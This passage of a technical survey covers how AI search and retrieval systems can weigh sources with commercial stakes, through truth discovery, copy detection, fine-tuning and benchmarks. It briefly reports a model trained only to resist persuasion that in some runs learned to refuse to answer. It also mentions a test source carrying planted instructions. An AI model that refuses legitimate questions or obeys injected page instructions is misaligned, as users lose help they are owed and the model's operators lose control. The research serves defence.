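That dependence is the main obstacle to using the harness on search results. In the shopping task, the model could compare the prices and descriptions itself. But it can't measure how much smoke a purifier removes, and if its only figures come from the maker, the second call will use them to value "buy A". Keeping the sales pitch out of that call would still remove the effect of confident wording.

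The harness also has no input for stake, since it calculates trust in an adviser only from the apparent value of what he recommends. A developer could account for stake by adjusting the starting level of trust. If an action looks fairly good, with a value of 0.6, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.59, but trust in an adviser who starts at 0.3 because the maker pays him rises only to 0.40. The starting level would have to depend on the claim, or the same adviser would also start with low trust on the size of the filter.

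## Estimating reliability by comparing sources with each other

The trust-tracking harness needs a starting level of trust for each adviser, and nobody can set one by hand for millions of websites. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate reliability by comparing what the sources say. Accurate sources agree because a question usually has one true answer, while mistaken sources tend to make different mistakes. This pattern holds for honest errors but fails when many pages repeat the same sales claim.

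### Truth discovery

*Truth discovery* is a family of methods that estimate the true answers and the sources' reliability together. These methods first give all sources equal weight and take a vote on each question. They then score each source by how often it matches the winning answers, vote again with the scores as weights, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

Suppose five sources answer four questions about purifiers:

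| | Laboratory | Consumer group | Magazine | Blogger | Maker of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which purifier removes the most smoke? | B | B | B | C | A |
| How wide is A's filter? | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 38 cm | 40 cm |
| How loud is A at full power? | 60 dB | 60 dB | 55 dB | 58 dB | 50 dB |
| How long does A's filter last? | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| **Score after round 1** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
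| **Score after round 2** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In round 1, the winning answers are B, 40 cm and 60 dB. Filter life is tied between 6 and 12 months, so the software leaves it undecided and scores each source on the other three questions. In round 2, the votes for 6 months total 2.00 and those for 12 months total 0.33, which breaks the tie. The other answers stay the same, and a third round would change nothing.

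Real systems use probabilities instead of counting matches. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) multiplies the odds of an answer by nA/(1 − A) for each source that gives it, where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. If n is 5, the factor is 45 for a source that is 90% accurate and 7.5 for one that is 60% accurate. Two of the weaker sources have a combined factor of about 56, so an answer they share narrowly beats one given only by the better source. Multiplying the factors is correct only if the two sources reached their answers independently.

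These methods do well on plain facts. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected data from 55 stock-price sites and 38 flight sites. Only 70% of the correct values came from a majority of sources, but truth-discovery methods found the right value for 96% of items on average. No method was consistently the best.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to 2.8 billion statements, such as a person's nationality, that software had extracted from web pages. Each source started with an assumed accuracy of 0.8. The system estimated the probability that each statement was true, reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeated both steps. It also estimated how often the software had extracted statements incorrectly, so that these errors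 would not lower a site's accuracy score.

The method scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, and the scores had little relation to popularity. Fourteen of 15 gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The researchers then manually checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their statements were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, could earn a high score by repeatedly stating that the films were in Hindi. A purifier maker could do the same by listing hundreds of correct dimensions, and the high score would then make its boasts seem more credible.

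### Weighted votes in retrieval

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the same loop to retrieval-augmented models in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. In a preparation stage, a language model answers a set of questions without known answers, writing a separate answer from each source's documents. The system then alternates between estimating the right answers and scoring the sources.

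When a user asks a question, the system looks for relevant documents in the most reliable sources. The model answers from each source separately, and the system takes a weighted vote on the answers. If a source with a weight of 0.9 gives B and two with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 give A, B wins by 0.9 to 0.7.

The weighted vote did better than both plain retrieval and an unweighted majority vote. But the test suited the method, because the team built its unreliable sources independently and spread their errors over nine wrong answers. If the errors are spread evenly, two mistaken sources agree only one time in nine, whereas two websites that print the same press release always agree.

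*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates its source reliability scores after every query instead of estimating them in advance. The system could therefore respond sooner when a good blog starts selling its recommendations. It also chooses which sources to consult in proportion to how useful they have been, so sources that prove useful early get more chances to do so again.

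### Scoring sources on informative agreement

A source can also agree with others without knowing anything. If most purifiers work, a blogger who praises all of them will usually match the majority. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a four-step method designed to give no credit for this kind of agreement.

1. To judge a source, a language model drafts a summary from all the other sources and splits it into single claims. The source can't influence the claims it will be judged on.
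2. The model reads each source and records whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The system scores the source on how far its agreement with its peers exceeds what their general habits would produce.
4. It drops every source below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest.

For a source *i*, a peer *j* and a claim *k*, the score in the third step is:

score = [i and j agree on claim k] − [i's stance on claim l matches j's stance on claim m]

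Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *k*, *l* and *m* are three different claims. The system averages the result over all claims and peers. Suppose a blogger supports every claim and a peer supports 70% of them. They agree on the same claim 70% of the time, but their stances on two unrelated claims also match 70% of the time, so the blogger scores 0. This is useful for commercial text, because scoring by simple agreement would reward a page that praises everything.

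The system splits the sources into two random groups and judges each group on claims taken from the other. With seven sources, this cost about seven US cents per question.

### The theorem on truthful reporting

The main theorem concerns what happens as the number of claims grows. In the limit, a source that researches its subject and reports honestly expects a payoff at least as high as it would get from any other strategy. Its payoff is strictly higher than that of a source whose statements don't depend on the facts. The proof needs a threshold low enough for honest sources to pass, and it rests on these assumptions:

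- The claims are independent of each other and equally likely to be true.
- Once the truth of a claim is fixed, the sources' stances on it are independent, so nobody copies.
- The other sources are informative on average.
- What a source leaves out is a fixed feature of the page, not a strategic choice.
- A source gains a fixed amount from being included in the summary, and this is more than the cost of research.

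The last two assumptions exclude most of what makes a seller an interested source. The seller of A chooses which test results to withhold. It also gains from sales, so it would rather appear in a summary that recommends A than in one that recommends B, but the theorem treats the two as equally good.

A second theorem shows that honesty is strictly better than lying, but only for sources that lie on at least a chosen share of the claims. A manufacturer's page with 19 true specifications and one false boast could fall below that share.

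### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions with seven documents each. Four were faithful paraphrases of a reference text, one was a short correct answer, one was deceptive, and one contained planted instructions.

| Percentage of correct answers | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all sources | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5 | 30.2 |
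| Separate filter for majority claims | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Informative agreement | 72.3 | 77.1 |

These are large gains, but the four faithful documents all came from the same passage. In effect, the method favored a group of sources that copied each other, and the copied text happened to be true.

The team also tested a bloc of four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by simple majority gave the bloc a score of about 0.93 and the truthful sources negative scores. Informative agreement gave the bloc almost exactly 0 and the truthful sources about 0.03. With informative agreement, 74.2% of final answers were correct, compared with 9.5% for the majority rule. This bloc was easy to catch because it took the same stance on everything, whereas sellers who repeat a press release support some claims and contradict others, as informed sources do.

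On 43 questions with real web pages, the method answered 65.9% correctly, against 46.3% for an ordinary summary. It separated the sources much less clearly on these pages. The deceptive source had an average score of 0.047, and the lowest-scoring truthful source had 0.049. Only the source with planted instructions scored clearly lower, at 0.021.

### When three sources repeat the maker

Now suppose the magazine and the blogger stop checking anything and publish the maker's press release. The laboratory, the consumer group and the maker give the same answers as before.

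| | Laboratory | Consumer group | Magazine | Blogger | Maker of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which purifier removes the most smoke? | B | B | A | A | A |
| How wide is A's filter? | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| How loud is A at full power? | 60 dB | 60 dB | 50 dB | 50 dB | 50 dB |
| How long does A's filter last? | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| **Score after round 1** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
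| **Score after round 2** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The maker's score has risen from 0.25 to 1.00, although its own page has not changed, and the laboratory's has fallen from 1.00 to 0.25. The first vote on smoke was 3 to 2 for A, and the second, with the new weights, is 3.0 to 0.5. Copies can already sway a model through repetition bias, and here they also give the copiers more weight on every later question.

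This works only if the seller spreads more than one claim. If the magazine and the blogger had copied only the answer about smoke, A would still have won the first two rounds. But the laboratory and the consumer group would have gained weight from the questions about noise and filter life, and B would have won the third round by 1.50 to 1.25.

Informative agreement also fails on the second table. Suppose the drafts mention both versions of each disputed fact, which makes seven claims, counting the filter's width. If the subtracted term takes its average value, the three sources with the press release each score 0.07, and the laboratory and the consumer group each score −0.18. At the 0.06 threshold Jiang and colleagues used in their main tests, the system would drop the two independent sources and write its summary from the press release.

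They acknowledge that if ten sources make a claim and one contradicts it, agreement alone gives no reason to believe the dissenting source. They suggest removing near-duplicates first, which would catch a reprinted press release but miss three paid bloggers who each wrote their own praise.

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure in four established truth-discovery methods. The methods had to use bookshops' listings to identify who wrote each of 100 books, and the researchers added fake sources to those listings.

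| Percentage of books answered correctly | Ten fakes, each with a different wrong answer | Ten fakes, all with the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| CRH | 58 | 23 |
| CATD | 55 | 10 |
| ACCU | 53 | 6 |
| TruthFinder | 53 | 1 |

Most of the collapse in accuracy came as the number of identical fakes rose from three to ten. For a typical book, only four honest shops spelled the correct authors' names the same way, so a few fakes could outnumber them. Smaller groups of fakes can even help a method identify who is lying. In a second dataset, with about 20 honest answers per item, ACCU got 100% right with five identical fakes and 0% with ten. It is therefore much easier for fake reviews to mislead a method about a niche purifier with three independent reviews than about a famous one with fifty.

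### Detecting copies

Copy detection looks for shared mistakes, because accurate, independent sources often give the same right answer but rarely the same wrong one. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate, there are five possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. By the formulas in *Data Fusion*, each shared true answer is 1.2 times as likely if one source copies the other as if they are independent, while each shared false answer is about 20 times as likely. In an example about US state capitals, *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) puts the probability that two copying sources are independent at 0.00004.

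The software has to identify the mistakes correctly, though. In the second purifier table, it has already accepted the press release, so it counts three answers shared by the laboratory and the consumer group as false. These make copying almost 10,000 times as likely as independence for that pair, compared with only about twice as likely for the maker and the magazine, so the wrong pair looks more likely to have copied. This is less likely to happen with more data, because copiers will also share errors on questions where the rest of the web outvotes them.

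*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that simple methods can miss copying when several sources copy from one source or when a source copies from another copier. A wrong guess about who copies whom can make the results worse, as Li and colleagues found with the stock and flight data.

### Grouping sources by owner or payer

Where ownership and payment records exist, the system does not need to infer dependence from the answers. If the maker paid the magazine and the blogger, the system can give the three one vote between them. B then wins on smoke by 2 to 1, and after two rounds the laboratory and the consumer group each score 1.00 and the maker's group scores 0.25. This method also catches paid bloggers who write their own text, whom copy detection would miss.

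The rule should apply to both sides. If the maker of B had paid for the tests by the laboratory and the consumer group, those two would also share one vote, and the smoke question would be a tie. The system should group sources claim by claim, so that a magazine that took its own noise measurements keeps its own vote on noise. Grouping by payment misses a website that copies the press release for free, so the system also needs copy detection.

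### Trusted anchors

An *anchor* is an answer or a source that the developer has checked independently. Suppose someone measures A's noise and gets 60 dB. If the software sets its initial scores from that measurement alone, the laboratory and the consumer group start at 1, the other three sources start at 0, and B wins on smoke.

Anchors need to cover facts that a seller has a reason to misstate, and those facts also cost money to test. The filter's width would be useless as an anchor because all five sources report it correctly. If sellers learn which facts serve as anchors, they can report those honestly and exaggerate the rest.

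In "Knowledge-Based Trust", Dong and colleagues set the sources' starting scores using facts from Freebase, a public database, instead of giving every source 0.8. The error in the system's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. They also used Freebase to test the results, so the gain on facts not in Freebase may have been smaller.

Maguluri and colleagues anchor their estimates to sources instead of facts. Their system ranks bookshops by track record, including how many listings they have, and lets one established shop outrank any number of newcomers. It got 63% of the books right no matter how many fake shops they added. This protects against new accounts, but it would make matters worse if the magazine that reprinted the press release had been respected for decades.

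### Scoring each kind of claim separately

Most of these methods give a source one score for everything it says. Suppose the maker's website contains 17 correct specifications and three false boasts. Its overall accuracy is 85%, but separate scores would be 100% for the specifications and 0% for the boasts. The natural way to divide the claims is by whether the publisher benefits from having them believed, is harmed by it, or has no stake.

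Dividing the claims leaves less data for each score. Google's system extracted fewer than five statements from each of 74% of the pages in its data, and combined small pages from the same website to get more reliable estimates. A developer could similarly combine claims of one kind across many sellers, as the earlier estimate from self-promotional lists did with sellers' claims to be the best.

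## Training a model to discount interested sources

A stake label or reliability score changes an answer only if the model gives it weight. Developers can change that weight by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The examples have to show when a source's stake matters and when it doesn't, and each needs a target for how much the claim should change the model's belief.

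### Credibility-aware generation

The closest precedent is *credibility-aware generation*, which Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They found that models, including ChatGPT, made little use of credibility labels in the prompt, so they fine-tuned three small models on about 15,000 examples, which they built in three steps.

1. Search software scored each document or sentence for its relevance to a question, and the team converted the scores into the labels "high", "medium" and "low".
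2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that used the labels to reach that answer.
3. The model being trained learned to write this explanation from the question and the labelled documents alone.

Giving GPT-3.5 the answer meant that it didn't have to work out which documents to believe.

In one test, the models answered 480 multiple-choice news questions with three fake articles for every real one. Each fake carried the label "low".

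| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Labels and credibility training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

Some of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning rather than from learning about credibility. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same questions without labels or explanations, and that version scored 38.3% when tested with the labels. Credibility training helped more on questions whose answers change over time, where the ordinary fine-tuned version scored 58.9% and the credibility-trained version scored 82.6%.

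The training labels reflected only relevance, yet the models also followed labels based on a document's date or source. A model can therefore learn to follow labels regardless of what they mean, which helps developers who want to add stake labels. But in the news test, a model that treated "low" as "false" would have done very well. If a developer trained a model on stake labels in the same way, using examples in which interested sources were always wrong, the model would learn to reject vendors' claims even when they were true.

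Pan and colleagues argue for keeping low-credibility documents, because the labels are imprecise and discarding documents loses useful facts. Their trained model did better than models that discarded such documents, but those models hadn't received the same training, so the comparison doesn't show how much keeping the documents helped.

### Building the examples

Training data about stakes is built from *matched pairs*, two inputs with identical text that differ only in who is said to have written or paid for it. The table extends the pair to three payers, using the invented probabilities from earlier and a reader who initially gives the claim a probability of 0.50. It assumes that the maker of rival B is as reluctant to praise A as A's maker is to criticise it, and as eager to criticise A as A's maker is to praise it. It also assumes that a filter can be measured.

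| Text | Maker of A paid | Maker of B paid | Consumer group paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A works" | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| "A is too weak for large rooms" | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| "A's filter measures 40 by 30 cm" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

No simple rule reproduces this table. A model that discounts everything companies say would get both 0.95 values wrong, and a model that discounts all praise would get B's praise of A wrong. The admissions against interest matter most, because without them the model could learn to lower its belief whenever it sees a company's name.

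Each text should also appear in three versions, with the stake stated, implied or hidden. A stated stake is a line such as "The maker of A paid for this review". An implied stake might be a commission code in a link or the phrase "our engineers", so those pairs have to differ by that detail. When the stake is hidden, nothing in the input reveals the payment.

For a review with a hidden stake, a better target than 0.52 is the average over paid and unpaid reviews that look the same, even if the developer knows that the maker paid. With the earlier estimate that 17.7% of undisclosed posts are sponsored, that average is 0.72. The payment isn't in the model's input, so training towards 0.52 would push the model to treat the publisher's name or the style of the prose as evidence of payment.

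Teaching a model that copies of a claim add no evidence requires training examples made of sets of passages. One set could contain only the maker's announcement, and another the announcement plus nine reprints with new headlines and missing paragraphs. The target is 0.52 for both. A third set should contain two separate tests by independent laboratories, with a target of 0.94. Without it, the model may learn to ignore all agreement between sources.

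Writing the copies from a known original is safest, because models make mistakes when they label the origin of existing text. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested whether twelve models could tell first-hand testimony from relayed reports. Four made no mistakes, some mistook relayed reports for first-hand testimony, and small open models labeled nearly everything as relayed.

When the training examples use invented products, the developer decides which claims are true and how often sellers lie, so the model learns the developer's assumptions about sellers. Developers can check those assumptions against real claims with known answers, such as claims about noise or filter life that have been tested in a laboratory. The real claims should include true and false ones from both interested and independent sources.

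### Preserving the model's preferences

The least ambitious target is the model's own earlier judgement. Schuster and colleagues used it to stop Gemma-3-4B from believing a claim more because a source repeated it. They kept a frozen copy of the model as the "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to give the same answers when they repeated one of the passages:

loss = λ × D(teacher without repeats, student without repeats) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher without repeats, student with repeats)

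Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary inputs, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes. With λ set to 0.2, the second term had four times the weight of the first. The team then trained for another 200 steps on the first term alone.

The training data had 1,500 conflicts over facts about 12 invented people, places and things, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used 361 other conflicts, with governments and social media users as sources. When an unattributed claim competed with a government's, repeating the unattributed claim shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 percentage points. After training, and with a prompt to consider credibility, the shift was 9.55 points, which is 79.2% smaller. The model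 kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

The result is encouraging because it held for types of source absent from the training data. But the method preserves the original model's preferences among sources, so it can't teach a discount that model lacked. If the original model accepted every manufacturer's claims, the student would too, though ten copies of a claim would affect its answers little more than one.

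### Matching a calculated belief

A developer can teach a new discount by replacing the teacher's probabilities with calculated ones. The student would learn to put 0.52 on "works" when the maker says "A works" and 0.80 when the consumer group says it, with the remainder on "doesn't work". Matched pairs suit this target well because each member has its own calculated probabilities.

The calculation's weakness is that somebody has to choose its inputs. The 0.52 is based on makers praising 90% of the purifiers that don't work. If the real figure were 60%, the right belief would be 0.62, and training would have taught the model to discount the makers' praise too much.

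Some exercises have an indisputable right number. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy *r*. If the predictor's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the likelihood ratio of its hint is 3*r*/(1 − *r*). This ratio is 7 when the predictor is right 70% of the time, and 1 when it is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance.

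The models did not follow this rule. Hints from a predictor with 25% accuracy, or even 0%, still moved Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B substantially towards the suggested answer. In a related test, a professor's opinion moved the models more than a friend's or a dog's, which had about the same effect as each other. These models have only two or three billion parameters, so leading models may do better. Still, questions that state a source's track record would be an easy way to teach the arithmetic before moving on to sources with a stake in the claim, where no accuracy figure is given.

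### Rewarding correct answers

The third option is to reward the model for correct answers. This works without assumptions about how often sellers lie, but it needs questions with known answers, and the model learns whatever patterns happen to predict those answers.

Song and colleagues showed how easily a source's name becomes such a pattern. They trained three models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred response always chose the product that better met the shopper's request. Each product carried the name of an invented shop, and the team varied how often one particular shop had the better product.

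| Share of training pairs in which the shop had the better product | How often models chose that shop when products were equally good |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

The same training reduced the models' existing preference for Amazon. Before training, they chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of cases where the products were equally good. After training on 5,000 balanced pairs, they chose it in 50% to 52% of cases.

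Balancing is right when the source's name should make no difference, as with a claim about a filter's width. When makers praise their own products, balancing would remove the discount that the developer wants to teach. Suppose there are 1,000 purifiers that work and 1,000 that don't. Makers praise 980 of the working purifiers and 900 of the others, so 52% of their praise is true. Testers praise 800 of the working purifiers and 200 of the others, so 80% of their praise is true. A model rewarded for correct answers on these examples can learn both rates.

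Now suppose the developer adds a copy of every example with the payer swapped and the correct answer unchanged. Makers and testers would each have 2,880 favourable statements, 62% of them true. Knowing who paid would no longer help predict whether a statement is true, so the model would do best to ignore it. Swapped copies therefore suit claims in which nobody has a stake, while boasts and admissions need examples in realistic proportions.

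In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models evidence labelled high or low trust. The models returned a verdict, a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further. The researchers thought the label should affect only the confidence level and the decision to search, since labels can be wrong or an attacker may change them. They used swapped copies because they wanted the verdict not to depend on the label.

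Ordinary reward training did not produce that behaviour. For Qwen3-8B, swapping the labels changed 10.5% of confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after it, although labels were not part of the reward. The training set may have contributed to this, because the correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim that had a low-trust source. Adding copies with swapped labels reduced verdict changes in the 4B model from 8.9% to 7.8%, but had no detectable effect on the 8B model.

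One example from Su and colleagues shows where their rule conflicts with discounting sources that have a stake in the claim. The claim was that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the only evidence was two figures from the agency's website. When the website's label dropped from high to low, the model changed its verdict from "supports" to "not enough information". Su and colleagues count this as an error because the evidence was the same. But the agency has a stake in looking effective, and nobody else vouched for the figures, so some doubt is reasonable. The agency also keeps the records, though, so a complete change of verdict may be too much.

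### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The dispute about verdicts largely disappears if the model states a probability, because a probability can fall a little without changing the verdict. The reward then has to change too. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that a reward for correct answers alone encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. If the maker's praise is true 52% of the time, a model trained with that reward would do best by always answering "it works".

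Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained models with a reward based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (p − θ)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gives, and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The average reward is highest when *p* equals the real probability. For the maker's praise, the average reward would be 0.75 for an answer of 0.52 and only 0.61 for an answer of 0.90.

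Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, concerns biology experiments and does not test motives. Each of its 96,000 problems gives a hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The answers come from real experiments whose results the model doesn't see.

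Without training on the reward, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol could rank hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities scored no better than answering 0.5 every time. Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the reward made its stated probabilities match the real frequencies much more closely. A variant that outputs only a number, trained on a related score, was the best at telling true hypotheses from false ones, giving the true hypothesis the higher probability in 82% of comparisons, against 75% for Claude Opus 5.

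The most relevant result for discounting sources is how far each piece of evidence moved the model. When the untrained Qwen3 model answered without reasoning first, its updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. After training, its updates were close to the right size. A model that treats an announcement from a product's maker like a laboratory test needs this kind of correction.

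The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical variant on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score, depending on the area tested. Its probabilities were still on about the right scale, but it had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The scale may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in every area were true.

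If the same is true of sources with a stake in a claim, a model trained on purifiers and software might be suitably cautious about a maker of vitamin pills without knowing which of its claims to doubt. A real question about the best purifier may also have ten candidates and only one right answer, so a model used to claims that are true half the time would start by overestimating each candidate's chances. Igoe and colleagues suggest using the same approach to study how conflicts of interest affect a model's beliefs, but have not done so.

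### Source information in pretraining

Before fine-tuning, a model is trained on billions of web pages in *pretraining*, usually with nothing to show where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address above each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the rest so that the model would also work without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on ten standard tests as one trained on 50% more text.

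Random codes in place of the addresses worked equally well, so the addresses evidently helped by marking which documents belonged together, and their wording didn't matter. This suggests giving all websites with the same owner the same code, which Gao and colleagues did not try. Clean Air Guide, the imaginary review site, would then share a code with the maker of A.

Web addresses also affect how such a model behaves later. Putting the address of the trivia site factmonster.com above commonsense questions raised the model's accuracy to 60.9%, compared with 53.6% for the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised accuracy. A seller might therefore gain by choosing an address that sounds like a reference work.

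Labels more explicit than URLs may not help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that URLs sped up pretraining, while scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. Neither paper tested labels for who paid for a text.

Models can also learn during training which labels to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) invented aliases for famous people and gave each definition one of two meaningless labels. Only definitions with the first label agreed with the other training data. The team then trained the model on new definitions, some with each label, without other evidence of their reliability. The model absorbed more from those with the first label.

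The effect was small, though stronger in larger models. When a tag was usually but not always a good guide, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source. As in truth discovery, a manufacturer's correct specifications could therefore lend credibility to its boasts, unless the two kinds of claim had separate tags.

A model may also repeat an advertisement from memory, when there is no retrieved page to label. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into each training document, then taught the model to give the identifier with its answer. The model learned to name the right document reasonably often, even for documents not used in the second step. The documents were invented biographies, and the model needed several reshuffled copies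 of each. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that generates a tag for the source of its training data along with each response. Software could use such a tag to look up the source's stake in a remembered claim.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can also influence training through written guidance. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for "appropriate skepticism" towards content from unreliable websites. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, tool outputs, including search results, have "no authority by default", so a command on a web page counts only as information.

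These passages cover reputation and planted instructions, but not a reputable manufacturer that praises its own product without giving the model any instructions. A developer who wants the model to discount sources with a stake in the claim would have to add that to the guidance, with examples such as the filter dimensions to show where the discount doesn't apply.

### Memorised names and blanket distrust

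A model can score well in training by memorising which websites sell things. It would then fail to discount a new seller's claims, and would doubt a familiar seller even on matters where it has no stake, such as its filter sizes. To make memorising useless, the developer should include examples where a website has a stake in the claim and others where the same website has none. Invented website names also help, as long as the developer gives each name to sellers and testers equally often.

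Training a model only to resist bad claims can make it reject good ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that resistance training lowered the rate at which models adopted misinformation by 46 percentage points, compared with 38 for balanced training, which teaches both resisting and accepting. But when the researchers challenged correct and incorrect answers with "Are you sure?", the model trained only to resist had an accuracy of just 44%, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training gave the best results overall.

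Accepting an interested source means believing its true boasts when other evidence supports them. In the purifier example, more than half of the makers' praise was true. A training set made from exposed advertising scandals would contain almost no true praise.

### Graders that reward polish

Many training methods use software to grade answers, and that software may treat advertising as reliable. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes a reward based on an answer's structure, its correctness and whether the evidence supports it. The last part counts twice as much as each of the others. A second model scores this part by comparing the answer with each piece of evidence and keeping the strongest sign of support or contradiction.

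This is sensible if all the evidence is trustworthy. With commercial pages, "A removes the most smoke" could get full marks for support from a single brochure. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a well-structured wrong answer with full support scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A well-structured right answer that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts also scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the scoring would not favor the right answer.

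Rewarding agreement with sources has a similar effect. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on artificial questions with hints from an informative source and an uninformative one, and rewarded it for following both. The uninformative source had no influence on average before this training but a substantial influence afterward.

Graders should compare answers with measured facts where possible. The developer can also write every claim in both plain and polished prose, with true and false claims equally common in each style, so that polish doesn't predict the reward.

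### Sellers who adapt

Suppose a model has learned that a maker's admission of a fault is worth 0.95. Makers who notice this might add "too weak for large rooms" to pages about purifiers that are strong enough, if looking honest would gain them more sales than the admission would lose. Once they made this admission as often when it was false as when it was true, it would be worth only 0.50, but the model would keep using 0.95 until someone retrained it.

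A developer could avoid some of this by keeping the rates outside the model. The stake label would include how often such claims have recently proved true, and the training examples would vary that number so that the model learned to use whatever figure it was given. The developer could then update the figure every week without retraining the model. Small models currently handle stated accuracy badly, as the hint experiments showed, so this skill would need training. Someone would also have to keep checking sellers' claims against independent measurements, or the label would become as out of date as the model.

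## Testing whether a model cites advertisers as authorities

A developer who has trained a model to discount interested sources needs to know whether the training worked or only made the model distrust companies. Researchers have built several benchmarks for the sources behind AI answers, and most score the quality of the cited pages or how a model handles disagreement between pages. None appears to vary only the author's stake, so a developer would have to build that test from parts of the others.

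### Benchmarks of source quality

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,996 pages that 12 AI and search systems cited or returned for 100 queries, 20 of them about shopping. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality and openness about ownership. GPT-5 had the highest weighted score, 89.1 out of 100, and the search tool Tavily had the lowest, 78.3. Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the lowest neutrality score, 3.6, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5.

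Two of the criteria, ownership and neutrality, relate to a source's stake but don't measure it. A page gets top marks for ownership if it discloses who owns and funds it, so the maker of purifier A could earn a 5 by putting its name on every page, while an honest but anonymous hobbyist would score badly. Neutrality is mostly a matter of tone, so a company's praise for its own product could pass if it were soberly written. In a check on only 45 pages, the scoring model also differed from human graders by about half a point on both criteria. SourceBench has a small conflict of interest too, since one of its authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

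Seo and colleagues' score for a page's purpose comes closer to measuring whether a source has a stake in the claim. Only 5.1% of citations failed on it, although company pages made up about 21% of each model's citations. But the score comes from a fixed table with one value for each pairing of question type and purpose type, so it can't distinguish a boast from the filter dimensions on the same page.

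*NewsBench* (2026) describes a similar approach for news, in which GPT-5.2 sorts each cited source into one of six types, including "commercial content". But a newspaper article that reprints a manufacturer's press release could still count as journalism.

### Benchmarks of conflict and influence

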